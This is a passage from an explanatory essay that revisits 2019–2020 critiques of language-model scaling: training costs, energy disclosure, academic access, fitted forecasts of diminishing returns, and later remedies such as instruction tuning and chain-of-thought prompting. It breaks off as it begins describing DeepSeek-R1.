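People who live near data centres have more immediate concerns. On 3 November 2026, American voters decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents cite electricity bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026). None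 of these appears in the 2019 estimates, which covered only electricity, carbon and money.

Strubell and the Google researchers agreed that developers should publish their energy use, but few now do. Luccioni and colleagues found that direct disclosure peaked in 2022, when developers reported energy use or emissions for 10% of notable models. In May 2025, 84% of the language-model traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, went to models whose developers had released no information that outsiders could use to estimate environmental impact.

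### Whether anyone could afford it

Jerome Pesenti, Facebook's head of AI, accepted that scaling worked and objected only to its cost. In July 2019 he said that Facebook and Google were reaching the most computation they could afford for one experiment, and that this was "keeping me up at night" (VentureBeat, 2019). That December he told Will Knight of Wired that "When you scale deep learning, it tends to behave better" (quoted in Fudzilla, 2019), but predicted that the cost of a top experiment, then seven figures, would never reach nine or ten.

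Pesenti's starting point was about right. By the Google paper's figures, training GPT-3 took roughly 3.55 million GPU-hours. At the rental prices Strubell and colleagues had used for that type of GPU, $0.74 to $2.48 an hour, this would have cost $2.6 million to $8.8 million, about 200 times their estimate for GPT-2.

Pesenti was also right that costs could not keep rising tenfold a year, because that would have turned a $1 million experiment in 2019 into a $1 trillion one by 2025. Instead, the cost of the final training run for leading models has grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016, according to Epoch AI. But it continued well past Pesenti's limit:

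- Grok 4's training cost about $490 million, by the same institute's estimate, which is nine figures.
- A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, *The price of the frontier*, follows Epoch AI's estimates to July 2026. The costliest known run was still in the hundreds of millions, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4's in 2023. No single run in those estimates had reached ten figures.
- Spending on the research behind a model has reached ten figures. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computation for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million of it went on the final training of models it released.

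Strubell and colleagues found with LISA that a whole project cost far more than one training run, and that gap still exists at a far larger scale. Pesenti spoke of an "experiment", so the fairest comparison is probably with a single run. By that measure, costs reached nine figures within six years but had not reached ten by mid-2026, although on Epoch AI's trend a run would cost a billion dollars by 2027.

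Pesenti's forecast left out the revenue that models might bring in as products. In 2019 a language model was mostly a research expense. By 2025 Anthropic had revenue of about $4.5 billion a year, according to figures that Epoch AI takes from reports in The Information. That was less than half of the roughly $9.7 billion it spent, which included $4.1 billion on training.

Investors supplied most of the rest. They were betting on a large future business and were willing to lose money for years. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies expected to invest nearly $700 billion in AI in 2026. OpenAI had committed to spend about $50 billion on computation that year, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's spending on computation and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

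Computation also became cheaper. The estimate for Grok 4 assumes about $2 an hour for the H100, a more recent GPU. That is slightly less than the standard 2019 price of the type of GPU used for GPT-3, and the H100 can do about eight times as much arithmetic in an hour. The price of using finished models has fallen even faster, which helps attract customers. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Total spending has risen anyway, and Axios also calls this a case of Jevons paradox.

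Given what companies earned from language models in December 2019, it was reasonable to doubt that anyone would pay $100 million to train one. But Pesenti wrongly treated the budgets of the time as a fixed limit. Facebook, since renamed Meta, is now among the biggest spenders. It is unclear whether the spending can continue. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations by the third quarter. Companies in that position have to draw on savings or raise outside money.

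### Who could still take part

Some companies can afford to train the largest models, but most researchers can't. Strubell and colleagues argued that this hurts the whole field, because people with good ideas but little money have to work on something else, while well-funded groups get more results and then more funding. They wanted governments to pay for shared academic computing centres. Buying the hardware for the LISA project would have cost about $145,000, less than half the top price for renting it, and other projects could have used it afterwards.

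In *Green AI* (2020), Roy Schwartz, Jesse Dodge, Noah Smith and Oren Etzioni criticised "Red AI", research that pursues better scores regardless of the cost of training, and asked the field to reward efficiency as well as accuracy. According to a 2022 paper by Patterson and colleagues, the essay recommends comparing models by the number of arithmetic operations needed to train them, because energy use and carbon emissions are hard to measure.

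The Google researchers supported the aim but thought counting operations was a poor measure. Fetching a number from a chip's main memory can take about 6,000 times as much energy as one operation, so a model that does less arithmetic may still use more energy. In one case, an automated search found faster models that used 2.4 times as many operations. But outsiders can often work out the number of operations from a model's size and the amount of training text, whereas to work out the energy they would also need to know which chips and data centre the developers used.

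In 2021 Patterson and colleagues also accepted the complaint about access, writing that expensive training makes such research "unattainable for many researchers". They pointed out that anyone can rent efficient machines from a cloud company, and that Google gave researchers free use of about 500 petaFLOPS of computing power, or 500 thousand trillion operations a second. That would have been enough to train GPT-3 in about a week if it ran at full speed and did nothing else. But researchers around the world shared it, and Google could stop offering it for free.

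The gap in training between companies and universities has grown much wider since then. Grok 4's estimated training cost is about 3,400 times the price of the LISA project's hardware. Some smaller companies train their own large models, but their budgets also exceed those of almost any university department. Denain and Wu report that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, each spent between $140 million and $220 million on computation for research and development over about a year.

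The gap between companies and academics in using models has narrowed, because several companies let anyone download their models' parameters. In its review of 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer GPU matched the performance of the best models within about a year. Academics can fine-tune these models and study their internals, as Gurnee and Tegmark did when they looked for maps inside Llama-2. Universities can therefore run many of the experiments that critics called for in 2019 and 2020, as long as companies keep releasing models.

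Other experiments require training a model from scratch. To find out whether an ability came from a particular kind of text, for example, a researcher would retrain the model without that text. Universities can do this with small models, such as those in the BabyLM challenge. Only the companies that built the largest models can run the test on them, and they don't have to publish the result.

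## Forecasts of diminishing returns

In three papers from 2019 and 2020, researchers tried to calculate in advance how much a larger training budget would improve a language model. In each paper, they fitted a curve to existing results, extended it to a target such as human-level accuracy, and found that reaching the target would take an enormous amount of text or computation. These forecasts are among the easiest of the critics' claims to check because they contain numbers.

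### Grammar in 125 small networks

In *Quantity doesn't buy quality syntax with neural language models*, van Schijndel, Mueller and Linzen (2019) asked whether larger networks and more training text would fix grammatical mistakes. They trained 125 LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. The networks came in five sizes, and each trained on 2, 10, 20, 40 or 80 million words of Wikipedia. By a rough count, the largest had just under 90 million parameters, about one two-thousandth as many as GPT-3.

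The main test was whether a network made verbs agree with their subjects. It should give "The author has books" a higher probability than "The author have books". Harder sentences put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The movie that the guards like has drama".

Every network trained on at least 10 million words handled the easy sentences almost perfectly. On the hard ones, scores levelled off at around 80%, or 70% if the sentence left out "that", where guessing would give 50%. Networks larger than the middle of the five sizes did no better. Increasing the training text from 2 to 10 million words made a clear difference, as did going from 20 to 40 million, but the researchers found no evidence of improvement from 10 to 20 million or from 40 to 80 million.

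To forecast how much text would be enough, they assumed that every doubling of the text cuts the error by the same percentage. If the error is *E*₀ with *D*₀ tokens, and each doubling removes a fraction *r* of it, then with *D* tokens the error is

$$E(D)=E_0\,(1-r)^{\log_2(D/D_0)}$$

Suppose a network has a 20% error rate after training on 40 million tokens, and each doubling of the training data cuts that rate by a tenth, first to 18%, then to 16.2%. Reaching 5% takes just over 13 doublings, or about 370 billion tokens. The total depends heavily on the size of each cut. If each doubling cut the error rate by a fifth, 3 billion tokens would be enough, but if it cut the rate by a twentieth, the network would need about 5,500 trillion.

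Van Schijndel and colleagues took *r* from the step between 20 and 40 million words, which had produced the largest gain after the first. They concluded that every construction the networks had not yet mastered would need over 10 billion tokens to reach human accuracy. Most would need trillions for 99.99% accuracy, which they called "an impractically large amount of training data". Their appendix also gives the results from the other two doublings:

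| Sentence type | Tokens for human accuracy, from the step 10→20 million | From 20→40 million | From 40→80 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authors know many different languages and have books | 4 × 10⁷⁸ | 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| The movie that the guards like has drama | 7 × 10²⁰ | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| The same, without "that" | 10³⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| The authors laugh and have books | never, as errors rose | 9 × 10³¹ | 10²² |

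The forecast ranges from 10 billion to a number with 79 digits, depending on which doubling is used to calculate the rate, so it is of little use. The results did show that a little more text would not fix these errors, but the measurements were too noisy to support extrapolating thousands of times beyond the data.

The lower estimates soon became practical. Within a year OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, and by 2023 Meta had trained Llama-2 on two trillion. For near-perfect grammar, however, the preferred rate implies that nine of the eleven constructions would need at least 3 × 10¹⁷ tokens, a thousand times Epoch AI's estimate of all usable public text. If that curve applied to every language model, none could get these sentences right 99.99% of the time by training on more text.

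There were already reasons to doubt that small LSTMs could stand in for transformers. A transformer has direct access to every earlier token in its window, while an LSTM relies on a running summary. When Kaplan and colleagues trained both designs on the same text, the LSTMs predicted words near the start of a passage as well as the transformers did, but predicted later words less well. The transformers' advantage should matter less, though, for test sentences of about ten words.

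Van Schijndel and colleagues had also checked two transformers, BERT and the original GPT, which did no better than the LSTMs in seven of ten conditions. The check was sensible but imperfect. The transformers' scores came from someone else's slightly different test, which ranked the two verbs instead of comparing whole sentences. BERT also received no words after the verb, although it had learned to use words on both sides. Another researcher had reported much better results when BERT had the whole sentence.

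*When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, November 2020) provided better evidence by testing versions of RoBERTa trained on 1 million to 30 billion words. Nearly all the improvement on subject-verb agreement came between 1 million and 10 million words. Across 67 kinds of grammatical contrast, the models trained on 100 million words scored within 9 percentage points of people, and increasing that to 30 billion words added only 6 points. Many of the agreement sentences were easy, with subject and verb close together, so this is not a direct retest. But it suggests that transformers learn most grammar from far less text than the LSTM curve implied.

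More training text did not help on every task. Even after training on 30 billion words, RoBERTa never properly learned the rule that makes "Nobody ate more than two cookies" acceptable but not "Nobody ate at least two cookies". *How much pretraining data do language models need to learn syntax?* (2021) reports that models with less pretraining matched or beat those with more on three of six sets of grammar tests.

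Zhang and colleagues found the opposite pattern on broader language tasks from SuperGLUE. Scores rose fastest after a billion words of training data, and most showed no sign of levelling off at 30 billion. A researcher who measured only grammar in 2020 would have seen returns running out, even though they had barely begun on question answering.

### A billion hours for HellaSwag

Zellers and colleagues made a similar calculation for HellaSwag, their test of whether a model can choose the sensible ending to a passage. They compared models' scores with the computation used in pretraining, measured in hours on an RTX 2080 Ti, a fast consumer graphics card of the time. They then fitted a line on which each tenfold increase in hours adds the same number of percentage points. By extending it, they estimated that reaching the human score of about 95% would take a billion hours of pretraining, or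 over 100,000 years on one card. They called this a rough estimate and said it would hold "unless algorithmic improvements are made".

A billion hours on one card comes to 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP if the card does 10 trillion useful operations a second, somewhat below its peak speed in ordinary precision. That is about 115 times what OpenAI used for GPT-3. OpenAI has not published a figure for GPT-4, but Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10²⁵. According to the leaderboard that Zellers and colleagues keep, GPT-4 scored 95.3% in March 2023 with ten worked examples, and people score 95.6%. If these assumptions hold, the forecast of the computation needed for human-level accuracy was right to within a factor of about two.

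The models in between cast doubt on this apparent success for the curve. The table uses a straight line from BERT-Large's score to the forecast, and the line rises about ten points for every tenfold increase in compute. The compute figures for the first three models come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*.

| Model | Date of score | How it learned the test | Training compute (FLOP) | Score on the line | Actual score |
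|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | May 2019 | Fine-tuning | 5.3 × 10²⁰ | 47% | 47.3% |
| RoBERTa | July 2019 | Fine-tuning | 4.3 × 10²¹ | 56% | 85.2% |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | Examples in the prompt | 3.1 × 10²³ | 75% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Examples in the prompt | about 2 × 10²⁵ | 93% | 95.3% |

Tripling the card's assumed speed would lower these predictions by at most about four points, so the pattern does not depend on that guess.

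Within about two months of the first scores, RoBERTa scored almost 30 points above the line. It was similar to BERT-Large in size and architecture, but its developers had trained it for longer on more text. Based on the line, a score of 85% should have taken nearly 800 times as much compute as RoBERTa used. Grover-Mega, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from Zellers's university, also reached 75.4% that July.

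Part of the error was in the starting point. Zellers and colleagues had used BERT-Large as HellaSwag's filter, which probably lowered BERT-Large's score and so made the target look further away. RoBERTa may also have learned some of the test's quirks during fine-tuning. GPT-3 and GPT-4, which saw only a few examples, stayed much closer to the line, though with so few points this could be luck.

After RoBERTa, scores on the HellaSwag leaderboard rose slowly. The best fine-tuned entry reached 85.6% in March 2020, and no higher score appears until GPT-4's three years later. The leaderboard is incomplete because most developers reported results on HellaSwag's public practice questions instead. Even so, it shows how two months of rapid progress could mislead forecasters into expecting too much.

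GPT-4's near-human average also combines a score above the human one on the WikiHow questions (98.0% against 96.5%) with a score below it on the video captions (90.1% against 94.0%). Part of its score may come from memorised web pages and flaws in the questions, so a model can reach the forecast's target without having all the common sense that people use to answer the questions.

### Compute as the ninth power of performance

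The most pessimistic forecast covered the whole of deep learning. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, collected 1,058 papers on image recognition, translation, question answering and other tasks. They compared each model's error rate with the computation behind it, and defined performance so that halving the error doubles it. Their curves have the form

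$$C \propto \left(\frac{1}{\text{error}}\right)^{k}$$

where *C* is compute and *k* is a number fitted to the data. For question answering *k* was 7.7, so halving the error takes 2⁷·⁷, or about 200 times the compute. For image recognition *k* was 9, which makes it about 500 times. Two halvings would take about 260,000 times. Theory suggested that *k* might fall as low as 4, where halving the error costs only 16 times as much, so the researchers saw plenty of room for better methods.

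*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* includes a table estimating the cost of reaching various targets on 2020 hardware. Lowering the error on ImageNet, the standard image test, from 11.5% to 5% would take 100,000 times more compute and cost about $100 billion. Reaching 1% would cost 10²⁰ dollars. The researchers did not expect anyone to spend that much. They concluded that progress along current lines was "rapidly becoming economically, technically, and environmentally unsustainable", because the compute used in leading systems had grown about tenfold a year since 2012, mostly because developers ran more chips for longer.

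The numbers are much less certain than they look. An exponential curve fitted the data about as well as the power law, and it implied that reaching 5% error on ImageNet would cost 10¹⁹ dollars instead of 10¹¹. The 95% interval for the image exponent ran from 7 to 13.9, so halving the error might take from 128 to about 15,000 times the compute. The table's figures also don't follow from the headline exponent. With an exponent of 9, cutting the error from 11.5% to 5% takes about 1,800 times the compute, so the table's factor of 100,000 must come from a steeper curve.

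Most of the papers did not report enough detail to calculate the compute used for training. For SQuAD, a question-answering test, Thompson and colleagues found 60 models in 141 papers but could determine the hardware and training time for only 16 of them.

Branwen objected within days that the researchers had ignored the controlled experiments on scaling and fitted their curves to whatever results they found in the literature. Branwen was right that the July 2020 version ignored those experiments. Its reference list does not include Kaplan and colleagues' paper from that January. A revised version two years later discussed such work.

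In a controlled experiment, researchers train the same design at many sizes on the same text, so that differences in the results come from scale. Published models may also differ in design, data, tuning and budget. A curve fitted to their results will overstate the benefit of compute if newer models also use better methods, and understate it if some large models were badly tuned. These effects are hard to separate using a collection of papers, although Thompson and colleagues tried to estimate the effect of better algorithms, and found that three years of progress improved results as much as about ten times the compute.

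Few developers of large language models have tried to gain the last few points on the benchmarks in that table, so its targets are a poor way to judge the forecast. HellaSwag is a rough substitute. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the error fell from 20.7% to 4.7%, a factor of 4.4. If the compute needed rose with the 7.7th power of that factor, GPT-4 should have taken about 90,000 times as much compute as GPT-3. Epoch AI estimates that it took about 67 times as much, which corresponds to an exponent below 3.

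HellaSwag is a different test from SQuAD, and GPT-4's developers had nearly three years of improvements in methods, worth about another factor of ten by the paper's estimate. Even multiplying the two factors gives only about 670. Thompson and colleagues were right that progress would require more efficient methods, but they greatly overestimated how much compute it would also require.

### The curve that both sides could cite

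The controlled experiments were no more cheerful at first sight. Kaplan and colleagues found that if a developer divides a compute budget *C* sensibly between model size and text, the loss follows

$$L(C)=\left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

where *C*_c is a constant that depends on how the software cuts text into tokens. Only the exponent matters for comparing two budgets. With ten times the compute, the loss is multiplied by 10⁻⁰·⁰⁵, or 0.89, so it falls by about 11%.

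| Increase in compute | Loss remaining | Example, starting from a loss of 3.00 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 97% | 2.90 |
| 10 times | 89% | 2.67 |
| 100 times | 79% | 2.38 |
| 1,000 times | 71% | 2.12 |
| 1,000,000 times | 50% | 1.50 |

Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. In Thompson and colleagues' terms this is a *k* of 20, much worse than their 7.7 or 9. Each tenfold increase in compute also lowers the loss by less than the one before (0.33 in the example, then 0.29, then 0.26), while taking ten times as much compute. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "there are diminishing returns with increasing scale", so a sceptic could quote the paper without distorting it.

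Supporters noticed that the same curve followed a power law, which is a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes, over many orders of magnitude. A developer could therefore train small models, extend the line, and predict the loss of a far larger model before paying to train it. The other three curves did not allow predictions nearly as precise.

The two sides also disagreed about how much an 11% lower loss matters. Text is partly unpredictable, so no model can reach a loss of zero. Suppose the unavoidable part is 1.6 and a model's loss is 2.0. Lowering the loss to 1.8 cuts it by 10%, but removes half of the avoidable part. Kaplan and colleagues therefore suggested measuring how far a model's loss is above the unavoidable part, and warned that smooth improvements in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability". They compared this to economic growth, whose steady total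 doesn't show which inventions produced it.

That was a conjecture, and a falling loss might also bring nothing a user would notice. Later research supports the caution. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that while average loss can follow a smooth power law, some tasks improve steadily with scale, others level off and a few get worse. Forecasters can now do better than in 2020, but not by using the loss alone. The paper's neural network, trained to forecast accuracy on 66 tasks from the earlier course of training, was off by 2.0 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for a standard fitted curve.

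Kaplan and colleagues themselves forecast a limit, which both sides mostly overlooked. According to their formulas, it was best to use most of any extra compute for larger models and add text only slowly. But another of their curves showed how low the loss could go with a given amount of text. If both curves continued, the predicted loss would eventually drop below that minimum, which is impossible, so at least one of the curves had to fail by the point where they crossed.

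"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) estimated that its trends for compute and data would contradict each other at about 10,000 petaflop-days (8.6 × 10²³ FLOP), a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, though these figures could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. The paper conjectured that language models might reach their best possible performance there, having extracted all the reliable information in text. GPT-3, which OpenAI trained a few months later, used more than a third of that compute.

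Models have since gone well past the crossing point. GPT-4's estimated compute is over 20 times higher, and Llama-2 was trained on two trillion tokens, twice the amount at that point. The mistake was the advice to add text slowly, which the Chinchilla study corrected by increasing text and parameters together. Developers who followed that approach avoided the contradiction, at least until they began to run short of new text.

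Kaplan and colleagues had admitted that without a theory it was hard to know when to trust their curves. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) provides part of such a theory. It uses two measurements of the text to predict how fast loss falls as a model trains on more of it. The first is how quickly the connection between two tokens weakens as they get further apart, and the second is how much easier the next token becomes to predict as the model sees more of what came before. The formula has no adjustable numbers, and it closely matched the results when the researchers trained GPT-2-style and Llama-style models on two datasets. This makes the curve for text look less like a coincidence, but does not explain the curve for compute.

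### Wrong curves or wrong budgets

The three forecasts failed in different ways. The grammar curve was unreliable from the start, because its slope came from one doubling in small networks of a design the field was abandoning. The HellaSwag line was badly wrong for fine-tuned models but surprisingly accurate for GPT-3 and GPT-4. Thompson and colleagues' curves were too steep, at least in the one comparison that can be made with large language models.

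The critics were more consistently wrong about what people would pay for. The estimate of "a billion hours" was for one graphics card, but large models are trained on many at once. If 25,000 newer chips each did 150 trillion useful operations a second, they would finish the same work in about 111 days. The trillions of tokens that van Schijndel and colleagues called impractical were already on the web, and anyone with enough computers could process them.

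The forecasts also estimated the cost of progress on each benchmark separately. Nobody would spend $100 billion just to lower the error on ImageNet, or pay for GPT-4 just to finish captions on HellaSwag. But GPT-4's HellaSwag score was a by-product of training a model that could also write software and answer customers' questions, so the cost was spread over every task for which someone would pay. Pesenti's forecast also left out this revenue.

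All three predictions assumed that methods would stay the same, though the researchers wanted them to change. Van Schijndel and colleagues were arguing for designs that learn from less data, and Thompson and colleagues wrote that the field must either find more efficient methods or stagnate. Readers could easily take figures like 10²⁰ dollars to mean that progress was about to stop. The better methods that followed showed that this impression was wrong, but they did not disprove the claim that the old methods would have been too expensive.

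In mid-2019, it was reasonable to extrapolate from a handful of models, since hardly anyone had published better evidence about language models. This was harder to defend by July 2020, when Kaplan and colleagues' measurements had been public for six months and GPT-3 for six weeks. A forecast about the limits of compute made then should have dealt with both.

### Later claims that scaling had stalled

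Similar predictions came from inside the industry in November 2024. The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Days later Sutskever, who had left OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. Marcus took the reports as confirmation of what he had been saying for years. The argument resumed in August 2025, when many users found GPT-5 a smaller advance than they had hoped.

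These claims came from people who had seen or heard about the results of very large training runs, which made them better informed than an extrapolation from BERT. But most of the results were unpublished, so outsiders could not tell whether the loss had departed from its predicted curve or had followed the curve and disappointed people anyway. The second would not be surprising, because under a power law each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before.

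A power law also doesn't imply that progress slows down from year to year. If developers quadruple their compute every year, the 0.05 exponent lowers the loss by about 7% each year. Progress would slow when spending grew more slowly or developers ran out of training text. The return on each extra dollar can therefore diminish while the models improve at a steady annual pace.

Models have improved faster since then. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, when claims of a wall were most common. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure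 were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The main measurement behind this is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure dropped to 1.4. Bot Mutiny suggests this may be because earlier scores understated Anthropic's models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

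Even the lowest of these estimates is hard to reconcile with a stall. But the acceleration supports the original case for scaling less than it might seem to, because METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR tentatively guesses that about 80% of the acceleration comes from AI systems helping with the research, such as by writing code and running experiments. A sceptic who said in 2020 that larger models would need better methods could accept all of this, but probably did not expect the models to help find those methods.

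## Whether scaling or other methods overcame the failures

The leading systems of 2026 are larger than GPT-3, but developers also train them in new ways and let them run programs while they work, so their successes don't show that scaling alone was enough. The best evidence comes from experiments that changed one thing and held the rest fixed.

### Two remedies proposed in 2020

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper in which GPT-3's developers introduced the model, contains some of the clearest doubts about scaling alone. Its limitations section says that scaling pure prediction "is likely to hit limits", and that developers would probably have to add a different approach. One reason is that training weights every token equally, so an error on the word "the" counts as much as an error on a dose of medicine. Another is that a useful assistant should take actions towards a goal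 rather than only predict text. The model also has no experience of video or the physical world. The paper suggests learning from people what the model should aim for, fine-tuning with reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and adding images.

Bisk and colleagues had pointed out that doubling a model's size raised the best score on the LAMBADA word-prediction test by only 1.5%. They concluded that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward". GPT-3's developers answered that their model had raised the record by another 8 points, and that the path still looked promising.

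Three months earlier, Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, had proposed a more drastic change. He wanted "robust" AI, which would apply its knowledge as dependably as an ordinary adult does. His plan had four parts:

1. A hybrid design would combine a learning network with symbol manipulation, meaning rules that operate on variables, as ordinary computer programs do.
2. The system would have a large store of knowledge, some of it built in from the start. Much of this would be abstract, such as the fact that liquid escapes from a broken bottle.
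3. It would have tools for reasoning with that knowledge, even when the knowledge was incomplete.
4. It would build "cognitive models", which are running records of the people and things in a situation and how they change.

Marcus based his case for symbols partly on a small experiment. He trained a simple network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which end in 0. It copied new even numbers correctly but turned 1111 into 1110. Adding more units or layers did not help. A one-line program that returns its input would work for every number. He thought GPT-2 lost track of the laundry for a related reason: it had no record of the laundry that it could update.

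He predicted that robust AI would need both learning and symbols, and wrote that expecting reasoning to emerge from larger training texts was "like waiting for a miracle". He also doubted that a transformer could even supply the input for a separate reasoning program, since it did not build a model of the situation from the text.

Marcus's best example of rich reasoning was Cyc, a long-running project to write common sense down as logic. Cyc could draw subtle conclusions about *Romeo and Juliet*, but only after engineers had translated the plot into logic by hand. Marcus admitted that nobody knew how to automate this translation, which left a large gap in his proposal. GPT-3's developers proposed changing how an existing network was trained, which was much easier to try.

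### Changing only the size

Comparing the eight sizes of GPT-3 is a better test of the effect of size than comparing GPT-2 with GPT-3, as supporters of scaling often do. The eight models had nearly the same design and were trained on the same text. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* describes GPT-2 and GPT-3 as "functionally similar", but GPT-3 was trained on much more text, from more varied sources, as well as being larger.

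The two largest versions differed greatly at arithmetic, as *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports:

| Task, with worked examples in the prompt | 13 billion parameters | 175 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | about half right | 100% |
| Adding three-digit numbers | under 10% | 80.2% |
| Subtracting three-digit numbers | under 10% | 94.2% |
| Adding four-digit numbers | under 10% | about 25% |
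| Restoring a word spelled backwards | almost never | 0.4% |

The larger model had probably not memorised the sums. Its developers searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17. Its wrong answers often came from failing to carry a one, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation.

In this case scaling fixed a failure without a new method. Anyone who had tested only the 13-billion-parameter version could have concluded that such models cannot do three-digit arithmetic. But the last row shows that size did not help with everything. Reversing a word is unusually hard for models that process text as tokens rather than individual letters. GPT-3 also had trouble with everyday physics, such as whether cheese will melt in a fridge.

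### Training on people's preferences

Some of GPT-3's failures had more to do with its training goal than with its size. When researchers asked it in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it produced more requests for stories. This is a reasonable way to continue a web page that begins with such a request, but it is useless to someone who wants the story.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI dealt with this. They hired about 40 contractors and trained GPT-3 further in three steps:

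1. The contractors wrote good answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked the model's own answers to about 33,000 prompts. A second model, called a reward model, learned to predict which answer they would prefer.
3. GPT-3 answered another 31,000 prompts. The reward model scored the answers, and training made high-scoring answers more likely.

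The contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to the original GPT-3, even when InstructGPT had only 1.3 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. At equal size they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the source, InstructGPT's answers included made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3's. This further training of the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, less than 2% of the 3,640 used for pretraining.

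This is strong support for the view that making models larger was not the best way to fix everything. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, more training of this kind was a better use of money than a larger model. But a preferred answer is not necessarily evidence of greater ability. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) describes a narrower test, in which models had to use written feedback to remove offensive words from a sentence:

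| Approximate size | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 1.3 billion | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| 6.7 billion | 8.7% | 5.4% |
| 175 billion | 38.5% | 35.6% |

Performance on this task depended almost entirely on model size. The small InstructGPT might write more helpful replies than the original GPT-3, but it could hardly do this task.

InstructGPT also did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, including translation, and it could still accept a false premise. When the researchers asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it gave several possible reasons. The contractors' ratings mostly made existing abilities easier to use. GPT-3 could often answer questions about code or write in other languages, but only with careful prompting. That fits Branwen's argument that many of GPT-3's failures came from the prompts.

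### Writing out the steps

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, improved reasoning without further training. They put eight example questions with answers in the prompt, as in ordinary few-shot prompting, but wrote out the reasoning before each answer. One test question concerned a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. The model produced the answer 27 when the examples gave only answers, but produced 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9 when they included the steps.

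On GSM8K, a collection of such word problems, this more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models (PaLM was Google's, with up to 540 billion parameters). Small models wrote fluent steps that made no sense, and scored lower than when they answered directly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) reports that the method began to help at around 10²³ FLOP of training compute, about a third of what OpenAI used for GPT-3. Nobody had trained a language model with that much compute in 2019, so a researcher who tried the method then, on GPT-2 for example, would probably have concluded that it was a bad idea.

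Wei and colleagues ran three variations to find out why the steps helped:

- They had the model write a row of dots instead of steps, which gave it extra computation but no reasoning. This was no better than answering directly.
- They put the reasoning after the answer. This did not help either, so the model must have been using the steps to reach the answer.
- They asked for only an equation before the answer. This helped with easy problems but did little for GSM8K, where most of the difficulty is in working out what the question means.

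In a sample of 50 wrong solutions from a 137-billion-parameter model, 46% had reasoning that was almost right, with a slip such as a calculation error or a missing step. The rest had serious misunderstandings. Going from the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM to the 540-billion-parameter version fixed many errors of both kinds.

Wei and colleagues agreed with the critics that larger models alone had "not proved sufficient" for difficult reasoning. But the models only needed eight worked examples in the prompt, which take little time or expertise to write. The written steps also partly serve the purpose of Marcus's cognitive models. Once the language model has written that three apples remain, it can use that number from the text in the next step.

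### Rewards for checkable answers

By 2025 developers were training models to reason at length without showing them how. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) give the fullest public account of the method from that period in *DeepSeek-R1*. They started from a 671-billion-parameter model that their employer, the Chinese company DeepSeek, had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

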